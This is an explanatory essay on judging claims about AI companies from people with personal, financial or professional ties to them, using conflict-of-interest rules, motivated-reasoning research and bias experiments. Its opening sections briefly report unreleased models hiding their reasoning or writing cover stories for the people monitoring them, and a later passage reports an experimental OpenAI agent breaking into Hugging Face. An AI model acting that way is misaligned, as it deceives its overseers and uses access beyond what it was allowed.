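# How to weigh claims about AI companies from people with personal ties to them

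## Why testimony from people close to AI companies is both needed and suspect

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Much of what the public hears about those systems, and about how carefully the companies handle them, comes from people linked to the companies, such as employees and founders, their spouses, friends and housemates, and investors and grantees. A *tie* is a personal, professional or financial link to a company. An *insider* is a current or former employee, founder or board member. A *tied speaker* is anyone with a tie who makes a claim about the company.

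People with personal ties to an AI company often know things that nobody else knows, so on some questions a reader who ignores them has almost nothing to go on. But they also tend to have more reason than a stranger to think well of the company or, if they left on bad terms, to think badly of it.

### What outsiders cannot see

The strongest models are often ones that the public cannot use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described internal models at the two companies far more powerful than anything on sale. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could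 slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Readers have no direct way to test the sources' claims or the companies' replies.

Decisions about how to guard a model inside a company are just as hard to observe. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quoted two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that companies had many times not deployed internal safeguards. Intentions are even harder to observe. Outsiders cannot know whether an executive would delay a profitable model before the choice arises, and perhaps the executive does not know either. But colleagues have at least watched that executive make earlier choices.

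Independent inspection would be the obvious way out, and some exists. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an awkward trade. A company's own statements benefit from inside access and carry a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may have no conflict and often lack the access. Most outside assessments use public information and public products, which rarely show under what conditions the company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. Only at the top level can an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and in January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. (Some of them work for groups that assess AI models, so they have an interest of their own in the case for more auditing.)

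METR, a donation-funded group that studies the risks of AI models, has had more access to AI companies than most outsiders. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR still depends on what the companies share. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, it relied partly on unpublished material from Anthropic. An outsider who relies on that review is therefore trusting METR and, to some degree, Anthropic.

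### Why the ties are so dense

Few witnesses know the AI companies well and have no link to them. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason and that came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. Funders belong to the same circles, and sometimes to the same families. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei.

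Because people in the Bay Area's AI community live and work close together, one person can easily have worked at one AI company, live with someone from another and have a grant from a foundation whose staff know people at both. *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, a community handbook from about 2022, describes overlapping social circles in Berkeley and San Francisco in which most of the senior or engaged Berkeley members worked on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy all had offices in San Francisco. Shared houses were already common in the city's technology scene. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* traces them to young startup founders who arrived in the 2010s and could not afford to live alone, or did not want to.

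Evaluators and the media also have ties to AI companies. The companies have given METR access to their models and let it use them for free, and METR discloses this alongside its conflict-of-interest policy. Chan and Manning, who complained about missing safeguards, have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI bought the technology talk show *TBPN* for more than $100 million in the spring of 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions to AI startups, produces its own podcast.

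Not everyone with a tie to an AI company is friendly to it. Steven Adler, who told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", used to work at OpenAI and has since co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. David Sacks asked on the podcast *All-In* what new evidence Coxon had brought. The question was reasonable, but it came from a panel of four venture capitalists on a show that favours rapid, unregulated growth in AI.

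Anthropic now employs more than 5,000 people, so one small circle of friends no longer describes much of its workforce. That description probably still fits the founders, the early staff and the people who work on safety, and the public hears more views on safety from them than from other employees.

### Taking someone's word for it

In a hypothetical case, a writer has a close friend who works at an AI company. The company has a new model that the public cannot use yet. The writer tells readers that the company tested the model carefully and that it is safe to release.

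For readers, this is *testimony*, a claim that a speaker asks them to believe because the speaker says it. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Leonard 2021) gives the everyday example of a friend who tells you that your team won last night's game. You know the friend is a reliable sports reporter, so you are right to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether you would also be right to believe a stranger on the street who said the same. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't come from other people's testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt. Reductionism may leave small children unable to learn from their parents, while non-reductionism seems to permit believing any anonymous blogger.

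The writer's friendship with someone at the lab matters on both views. A reductionist will want grounds for trusting this writer on this subject, and a good record on product launches is weak support for a judgement about safety testing. A non-reductionist starts from trust but may count the friendship as a reason for doubt. The friendship affects the chance that the writer would have called the model safe whether or not it was, though it doesn't make the model more dangerous. A likelihood ratio can quantify that effect.

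### Conflict, bias and dishonesty

A teacher who marks her own son's exam has a *conflict of interest* before she reads a word, even though she may well mark it fairly. Her judgement is biased if, without noticing, she gives a borderline answer a mark she would have refused another child. If she ticks an answer she knows is wrong, she is being dishonest.

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 report on American medicine, makes the same distinction. Its definition has three elements: a primary interest, which is what the professional owes to others, such as a patient's welfare or sound research; a secondary interest, which might get too much weight; and the conflict itself, which is the circumstances that create this risk. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to the secondary interest. Secondary interests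 include favours to friends and family as well as money. Most conflict rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, which doesn't make it more corrupting. Most secondary interests, such as friendship with someone at an AI lab, are legitimate.

Under this definition, a writer has a conflict of interest when a tie could pull their judgement away from what they owe their audience, whether or not it does. A writer's duty is vaguer than a doctor's, but it includes at least giving an honest and competent account of the subject.

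People who are told they have a conflict of interest often take it as an insult and reply that they would never let a friendship affect their work. The reply may be sincere, but pointing out a conflict need not be an accusation of dishonesty. The conflict remains, and the denial is weak evidence against bias, because people can be influenced without knowing it. The National Academies considered a better reply, that people should ignore the interests and judge the decision itself. They answered that most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Readers of a claim about an unreleased model are in the same position. Hostile readers make the opposite mistake when they treat the tie as proof that the claim is slanted.

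### How motivated reasoning works

Even an honest writer can be biased, and psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how this happens. In *motivated reasoning*, people reach the conclusion they want by searching for and weighing evidence unevenly, usually without noticing. For example, someone who drinks six cups of coffee a day reads a study that found caffeine dangerous, and immediately notices that it was small and relied on people's own reports of what they drank. Both objections may be correct, but the same reader would have accepted a small study that favored coffee.

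Psychologist Ziva Kunda's influential paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes between the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion and the goal of reaching a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion still try to justify it well enough to persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules of inference that favour it, and sometimes combine these into new supporting theories. Their goal biases this search by affecting what comes to mind. Because the reasons they find are real, they feel objective. They do not realise that they have used only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have made the opposite case.

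Because people need a justification, they believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", as Kunda wrote. She cites a study of sports fans whose team had lost. The fans kept their faith in the team when someone pointed out a fluke that had plausibly decided the game, but lost some of it when there was no such fluke.

Thomas Gilovich, who ran that study, later described the unevenness as a difference between two questions, as Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) explain in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. People in effect ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. The first is easier to answer yes to, because nearly any claim has some support, while nearly all evidence has a flaw somewhere. The second question can make people reason better. Dawson and colleagues gave 44 students a logic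 puzzle about testing a rule, which most people fail because they overlook the case that could refute it. When the rule, if true, linked the student's own personality type to an early death, 46 per cent solved the puzzle, compared with 10 per cent when it threatened only the other type.

A writer with a friend at the lab is likely to ask "can I believe this?" when told that the lab tests carefully, and will find some support, perhaps the friend's evident conscientiousness or a long published test report. When a critic calls the testing thin, the writer asks "must I believe this?" and may well find real faults in the criticism. Each of the writer's objections can be sound and the overall picture still lopsided, because the writer didn't look as hard for faults in the lab's account. An employee of a rival lab would be biased in the other direction.

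Being conscientious may not help much. Kunda suspected that when people want a particular answer, a strong wish to be accurate often makes the bias worse, because they put the extra effort into justifying that answer better. Nobody had seriously tested this at the time.

Kunda acknowledged that in many of the experiments, people who wanted different conclusions may also have held different beliefs beforehand, which could explain their disagreement even if their wishes had no effect. She thought enough studies had ruled this out to establish that motives matter, but she called the case for her proposed mechanism "by no means ironclad". The same doubt applies to the writer, who may think well of the lab because ten years of friendship have shown that this employee does not cut corners. That would be evidence strangers lack, but they would find it very hard to tell such knowledge from loyalty.

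### Capability claims and safety claims

People's wishes can sway their judgment more when a claim is vague. In one study that Kunda reviewed, people rated themselves above average more readily on vague traits than on well-defined ones. "Careful" and "safe" are similarly vague, so people with ties to an AI company may be quicker to apply those words to it than more precise ones.

A *capability claim* is about what an AI system can do or soon will do. A *safety claim* is about how dangerous a system is, how careful a company is, or what its leaders intend. Mills's article contains both. In it, an Anthropic mathematician uses an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without trusting the presenter or Anthropic. They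 have no comparable way to check insiders' reports that the newest models have become hard to control.

The division is rough. "Our next model is far stronger" is a capability claim, but outsiders have to take it on trust until they can use the model. Some safety failures, by contrast, become public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The writer's sentence contains two kinds of safety claim. The claim that the lab tested the model carefully is about the lab's conduct, some of which the friend may have seen. The claim that the model is safe to release is partly a forecast of what will happen once many strangers use it, and the friend's inside view helps less with that.

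To decide how much to trust the writer, readers need to find out what ties the writer has and whether any involve money, and estimate how strongly ties of that kind bias judgement. They then need to break the claim into parts and ask what the writer could know about each and what anyone else could check. Only then can they work out a *discount*, the amount by which the tie should reduce the weight of the statement. They should also look at who has resigned, who is criticising the lab and who has gone quiet, and examine those people's ties in the same way. The writer has to decide whether to cover the lab at all and what to tell readers about the friendship, and then limit a bias that may be impossible to feel. Some questions will remain open, and it helps to know which.

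## Finding out what ties a speaker has

Readers can't look up the hypothetical writer's friend at the lab, because no register lists friendships. Some marriages and most large grants are public knowledge, and a founder's shareholding becomes public when the company lists on a stock exchange. A search for ties therefore has to include both checking public records and asking the speaker directly, and it will still miss some.

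A sensible order is:

1. Note the date of the claim and which companies it helps or hurts. A warning about one lab may help its rivals.
2. Read what the speaker has published about themselves, such as a biography, a list of past jobs or a disclosure at the foot of an article.
3. Check what others have published, including grant databases, share filings, lists of board members and reports in established news outlets.
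4. Ask the speaker: "Do you, or does anyone you live with or are close to, work for an AI company, own part of one or get money from one?" That is harder to brush off than "Any conflicts?"
5. Put a date on every tie, because people change jobs, marry and sell shares.
6. Do the same for whoever disagrees with the speaker.

A speaker can answer the question in step 4 without naming anyone. Readers need to know the kind of tie and the company, but rarely the name of a partner or friend who has made no public claims. Searching strangers' social media to work out who lives with whom would harm people for little gain.

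| Tie | Where it shows up | What to ask | Which way it usually pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage and family | Disclosures, news profiles | Does your partner or a close relative work for an AI company or own shares in one? | Towards the relative's company |
| Shared household | Almost nowhere, unless someone discloses it | Do you live with anyone who works at one? | Towards the housemate's company |
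| Close friendship | Almost nowhere | Are you close to anyone whose work you are praising or criticising? | Towards the friend, who may disagree with their employer |
| Former colleagues | Job histories, author lists of papers | Where have you worked, and how did you leave? | Either way, through loyalty or grievance |
| Equity (shares or share options) | Stock-market filings, for founders and directors | Do you or your partner hold any, including from an old job? | Towards whatever raises the share price |
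| Grants | Funders' databases, annual reports | Who paid for this work, and where did they get the money? | Towards the funder's views |
| Hoped-for jobs or donations | Almost nowhere | Are you applying to an AI company, or asking its staff for money? | Towards the likely employer or donor |
| Any of these ties to a rival | The same places | Ask the same questions about competitors | Usually against the company |

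Records are most useful for finding ties at the top of a company. Lichtenberg (2026) used Anthropic's stock-market filing to report, in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, that each co-founder held about 240 million shares. Such filings don't list the holdings of ordinary employees, or of someone who left three years ago and now comments on the industry.

Hopes of working for an AI company leave even less of a trace, but they are common. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Some of the people they met there presumably wanted jobs at the company.

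### From the OpenAI grant to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic are unusually well documented, largely because he disclosed many of them. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was a non-profit at the time. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

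Near the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It added that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers in 2017 could find all these ties in two sentences. Open Philanthropy also said that it owned no equity in OpenAI and that OpenAI staff had reviewed the page before publication.

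It was harder to find out what anyone had done about these ties. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its aims, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether these advisers had given an opinion on their own employer, or whether Karnofsky had stepped aside from any part of the decision.

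Critics in the effective altruism community have criticised that gap, arguing that nothing in the funder's account suggests that anyone with a tie stepped back from the decision. They also point out that both Amodei siblings became vice-presidents at OpenAI after Karnofsky joined its board, though that order of events doesn't show that Karnofsky had any part in the promotions. Open Philanthropy counted the informal relationships as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate. The relationships may well have made the grant more useful, but they could also have made it harder to judge objectively.

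The 2017 disclosure on the grant page was out of date by 2021. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025) in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Anyone still relying on the disclosure would have thought Karnofsky was close to OpenAI, when the stronger tie was by then to Anthropic.

By early 2023 Karnofsky had also disclosed that Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He told a questioner that she had pledged 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and none of her OpenAI equity. With a stake in both companies, the household had less to gain from praising one over the other than from opposing a policy that would slow down both.

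In 2024 Karnofsky left the staff of Open Philanthropy, a funder, but stayed on its board when he joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end the confusion about his role in it, especially because he was married to an AI company's president. A critic replied that the conflict looked worse in a job that might influence national policy. The critic guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most money to lose if governments paused AI development, and said he might consider selling the equity.

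Karnofsky answered that the equity was his wife's to sell and carried voting rights, so selling all of it could affect how Anthropic was governed. He added that selling would do little about the conflict, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He had said publicly that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development, and he believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity if it had any effect. He didn't expect this to reassure everyone.

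Karnofsky's point about the marriage is persuasive, so selling shares cannot settle a question about a spouse. His point about the equity's value is more open to dispute. He was promoting a system in which companies would first set their own safety rules and governments might follow with stricter ones. Critics feared that companies would write rules that looked good and kept regulators away, which could raise the value of their shares.

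Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Anthropic didn't announce the hire, but Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile, and Mathews and Goldman reported the news on 13 February. Until then, only someone who checked that profile was likely to know.

A speaker's job titles may not show that they advised a company before joining it. The Berkman Klein Center's short official biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists Open Philanthropy, Carnegie and Anthropic as successive posts. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalled spending a lot of time advising Anthropic, starting about a year after it adopted its first policy. That would be late 2024, when he was probably still at Carnegie. It is therefore worth asking speakers "Do you advise any AI company?" as well as "Where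 do you work?"

Karnofsky wrote that 2026 post to defend a new version of the policy, whose development he had led. Many people had read the old version as a promise that Anthropic would pause unilaterally if the risks grew too high, and the new one dropped that. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader was astonished that people could write so much about the change without mentioning money. The reader pointed out that Dario Amodei would become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky would too, through his wife.

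The money was relevant to the discussion, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky's argument that rigid promises made years ahead can force a company into burdensome measures that protect little. He had also pushed for the change for about a year, so he was defending his own work, which was another reason to read him with care.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it possible to value the tie in dollars. The company's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Daniela Amodei held roughly 240 million shares, worth about $21 billion at that price before any donations.

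### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing ties

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the funder had changed its mind about what was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant, and the OpenAI disclosure stayed up.

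Readers of these grant pages should therefore infer nothing from a missing disclosure. Before August 2017 it was some evidence that the funder knew of no relevant tie, but since then it has been almost no evidence of that.

Staff at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, still have to disclose ties internally. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to list relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, former employers, and mentors or people they have mentored. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be to tell the other people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the case. The choice depends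 on how strong the conflict is, who else could do the review, and how biased the decision might be or look.

An older summary from Open Philanthropy described a conflict of interest in which a staff member's spouse is an executive at a grantee. Coefficient Giving now also discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, though it allows this under certain conditions. Taking a board seat like the one Karnofsky took in 2017 would go against that general advice.

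Funders have good reasons to keep such lists private. The lists include lovers and close friends who never chose a public role, and some of those relationships may be secret for reasons unrelated to grants. Staff might also leave things off if they expected the public to read their lists, and then the funder would know less too.

When a funder keeps its staff's personal ties secret, someone reading a grantee's report on AI safety has to trust that the funder's own legal team spotted any conflict and chose a strong enough remedy. Outsiders also can't see how often anyone steps aside. The funder could partly address this by publishing the kind of tie and the remedy without names, for example "the investigator has a close friend at this organisation, so a colleague made the decision". Readers might guess who the friend was at a non-profit with four employees, but they mostly couldn't at a large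 AI company.

Seniority also affects how strong a claim readers have to know about someone's personal ties. They had a strong claim to know about Karnofsky's engagement because he ran the funder and was joining the grantee's board, but they have a much weaker claim to know whom a junior grants officer is dating.

### Donations from AI company staff

The head of a small safety non-profit may own no Anthropic shares and know nobody at the company, but still have reason to want its share price to hold up, because Anthropic's employees may become important donors. Canelakes reports that about half of them take part in the company's programme for donating equity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion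 at $95 a share.

Anthropic's new scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But in a passage that Transformer quoted, Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still get much of its budget from people who do.

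Donors support work that seems sensible to them, and people who have chosen to work at Anthropic will probably see more sense in testing models and drafting standards than in campaigns to stop the company. Over several years, the groups doing the testing would grow faster than the groups campaigning, even if nobody threatened a reviewer and every researcher stayed honest.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says something like this has already happened. She accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her claim needs the same scrutiny as praise from a company's friend, since her group wants AI development to stop and did not get the money. A funder might also turn down a campaign because it expects the campaign to fail.

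Some groups refuse money from AI companies. METR told Transformer that it takes nothing from the companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. That policy would still allow donations from some Anthropic engineers, but METR added that it had generally been much stricter in practice and had turned donations down. A rule like this is a better safeguard than good intentions, but it is far from universal. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three other safety non-profits, had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff when Transformer wrote in March 2026.

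Another reply is that Anthropic's employees won't all think alike. Some may fund Anthropic's critics, and much of what they donate may go to malaria nets or animal welfare. The prospect of donations also hasn't kept everyone friendly. In late November Nolan described a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

New donors could make safety groups more independent, but only if those donors make their own choices. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. But Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new money.

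Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. They have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

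In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. The company has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. For most non-profits, though, the tie is still a donation they hope to receive, which no grant database will show. They can start adjusting to the money before it arrives. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected funding.

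Giving shares away removes only part of a person's interest in how well the company does. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the couple whose fortune supplied most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not named the non-profit. If it has kept the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

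A reader can sometimes find a tie without knowing which way it would bias the speaker. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A harsh report might have hurt OpenAI's prospects and helped Anthropic's, or frightened investors away from both. Writing "direction unknown" beside such a tie is better than guessing.

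A non-profit's accounts may not show where its money came from either, because AI company employees can give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can make grants to charities later, often anonymously. So it is worth asking the organisation how much of its income came from people with AI company equity, whether it is seeking more, and whether it has ever turned such a donation down. Transformer volunteered information about its funding in an article that described Karnofsky as a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. It disclosed in brackets that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was Transformer's main source of money.

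## Estimating how strongly a tie bends judgement

Once readers know a speaker's ties, they need to estimate how much each one matters. Psychologists and economists study this by assigning people to sides at random. If the two sides then read the same documents and reach different conclusions, their earlier beliefs are unlikely to be the cause. Comparing an AI company's friends with strangers would not rule out that cause, since the two groups may have disagreed from the start.

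### Experiments that assign sides at random

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) randomly assigned 98 MBA students to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a case where a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both sides read the same 27 pages and knew that a judge had ruled on the case from those pages. Before negotiating, they guessed the judge's award, and earned money or marks for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who got no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'.

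That gap is about 70 per cent of the award, even though the people involved had a reason to be accurate. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap shrank to $4,676, small enough to be due to chance. The students could evidently see the weaknesses, but most had not looked for them.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues had already used the same lawsuit to find out when the bias sets in. Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after reading it and guessing the award. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to change a fair estimate they had already made. The pairs who learned their roles first did reach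 agreement less often.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis comparing the original effect with no effect put most of the weight on no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success because the effect was in the same direction. The direction of this bias therefore seems better established than its size.

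Readers should check whether a claim was made before or after the tie formed. If someone published a view of a lab's safety record in 2022 and made friends there in 2024, readers should discount a revised opinion from 2026 for the friendship, but not the 2022 article.

A tie may bias judgement quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 students at two leading American law schools take part in a mock argument of an insider trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one acted as the judge. Afterwards each student anonymously predicted who would win at the Supreme Court. Half of those who argued for the government thought it would win, compared with a fifth of those who argued against it and 40 per cent of the judges.

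Most of these students had known their side for 40 minutes or less, but those who had known it for five days showed about the same gap. Spamann also reminded some students to answer as neutral observers, which made no detectable difference, though only about 50 of the advocates saw the reminder. *Role Induced Bias in Court* found that people who had acted as prosecutor or defence counsel still leaned towards their old side after giving up the role, even when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. So a researcher may see things an AI company's way even if they joined only last month or have recently left.

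Spamann's result is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. The gap of 30 percentage points is between advocates on opposite sides, so if both lean equally, each is only about 15 points from a neutral view. The smaller figure is the better guide when a reader compares a company's friend with someone who has no tie, and the full gap is the better guide when the friend is arguing with a rival's employee. Spamann also points out that an average gap of 30 points is consistent with 70 per cent of the students having no bias at all, though a reader can't tell whether a single speaker is biased.

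### Professionals who know which side hired them

Students playing lawyers for an hour might be easier to sway than people with training and a reputation to protect. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score how dangerous each offender was. They told some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

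The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the deception was necessary because real lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. In a real trial, a prosecution expert who gives high scores may always have given high scores. Murrie's experts had no such history with the side they thought they were working for, but they still tended to give higher scores for the prosecution and lower ones for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means a typical prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 80 per cent of the defence experts would.

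The bias was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which leaves more to the expert's judgement, than on a more standardised tool for predicting reoffending, according to earlier research reviewed in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026). This fits Kunda's evidence that people's wishes influence vague judgements more.

Otzipka and Volbert's own results were weaker. They recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess witness credibility, and gave them an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. The request for an assessment came from the defence, the child's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, experts working for the defence rated the child's account at about 20 on average, and those working for the child's lawyer at about 27. The differences between the groups just missed statistical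 significance. Two earlier projects shared the same materials, but only one found a bias towards the hiring side.

The German experts did differ in the evidence they picked out as most compelling, with those working for the defence leaning further towards facts that undermined the child's account. The difference was small and only just significant, but it suggests looking at a person's choice of evidence as well as their verdict. Two people could give an AI company the same overall mark while the one with the tie tells readers mostly about its strengths, and a check of the verdicts alone would miss that slant.

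Auditors are perhaps the closest match to people who judge AI companies, since a company pays them and outsiders rely on their conclusions. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the rules allowed no clear answer. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the second group 21 per cent. The first group's own valuations also favoured the company more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

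Several things probably reduced the auditors' bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All of the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried about how this reflected on them. The client was hypothetical, so it couldn't thank or fire them.

Both groups still rejected the accounts more than 70 per cent of the time. The role changed some answers, but the auditors' decisions depended mostly on something else, presumably the accounts. A reader who dismisses everything a tied speaker says would also lose the part of the speaker's judgement that the tie didn't determine.

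### Grant reviewers and people they know

These experiments tested the effect of holding a role for an hour, which is a poor substitute for years of friendship. Evidence on real personal ties comes mainly from research funding, where scientists judge applications from people they may have taught or worked with. Those ties are not randomly assigned, so the results are harder to interpret.

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) studied 114 people who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for 20 fellowships in 1995. Five reviewers rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. Applicants with a link to someone on the committee scored 0.22 points higher than equally productive applicants without one, after adjusting for sex, field, university and other factors.

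An applicant needed 67 "impact points" to make up 0.22 points by publishing. Impact points count papers and give more weight to those in widely cited journals. Sixty-seven was equivalent to about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*, and the average applicant had only 40 in total. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 29 to 105 impact points, because only about 14 of the applicants had a link.

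The reviewer with the link did not score the applicant, because the council's rules forbade it. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the other four reviewers had raised their scores for a colleague's associate. If they are right, a tie can influence people who don't have it. A grants officer with no friends at an AI company may still hesitate to criticise it if the officer's boss is married to one of its executives.

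A later analysis of applications for Swedish medical research grants in 2004 found that applicants linked to a reviewer still scored about 15 per cent higher. Women, who had scored lower than comparable men in 1995, by then scored somewhat higher.

Two officials of the Swedish Research Council disputed this reading in Läkartidningen (2009), a Swedish medical journal. They wrote that reviewers set their scores well before the meeting, without knowing whether a colleague had declared a conflict. Top scientists sit on the committees, and their collaborators may simply be better than average at designing projects, even compared with people who have published as much. The council's own study had found a link between ties and high scores in 2007 but none in 2006. (The officials were defending their employer, and the journal recorded that they had declared no conflicts of interest.)

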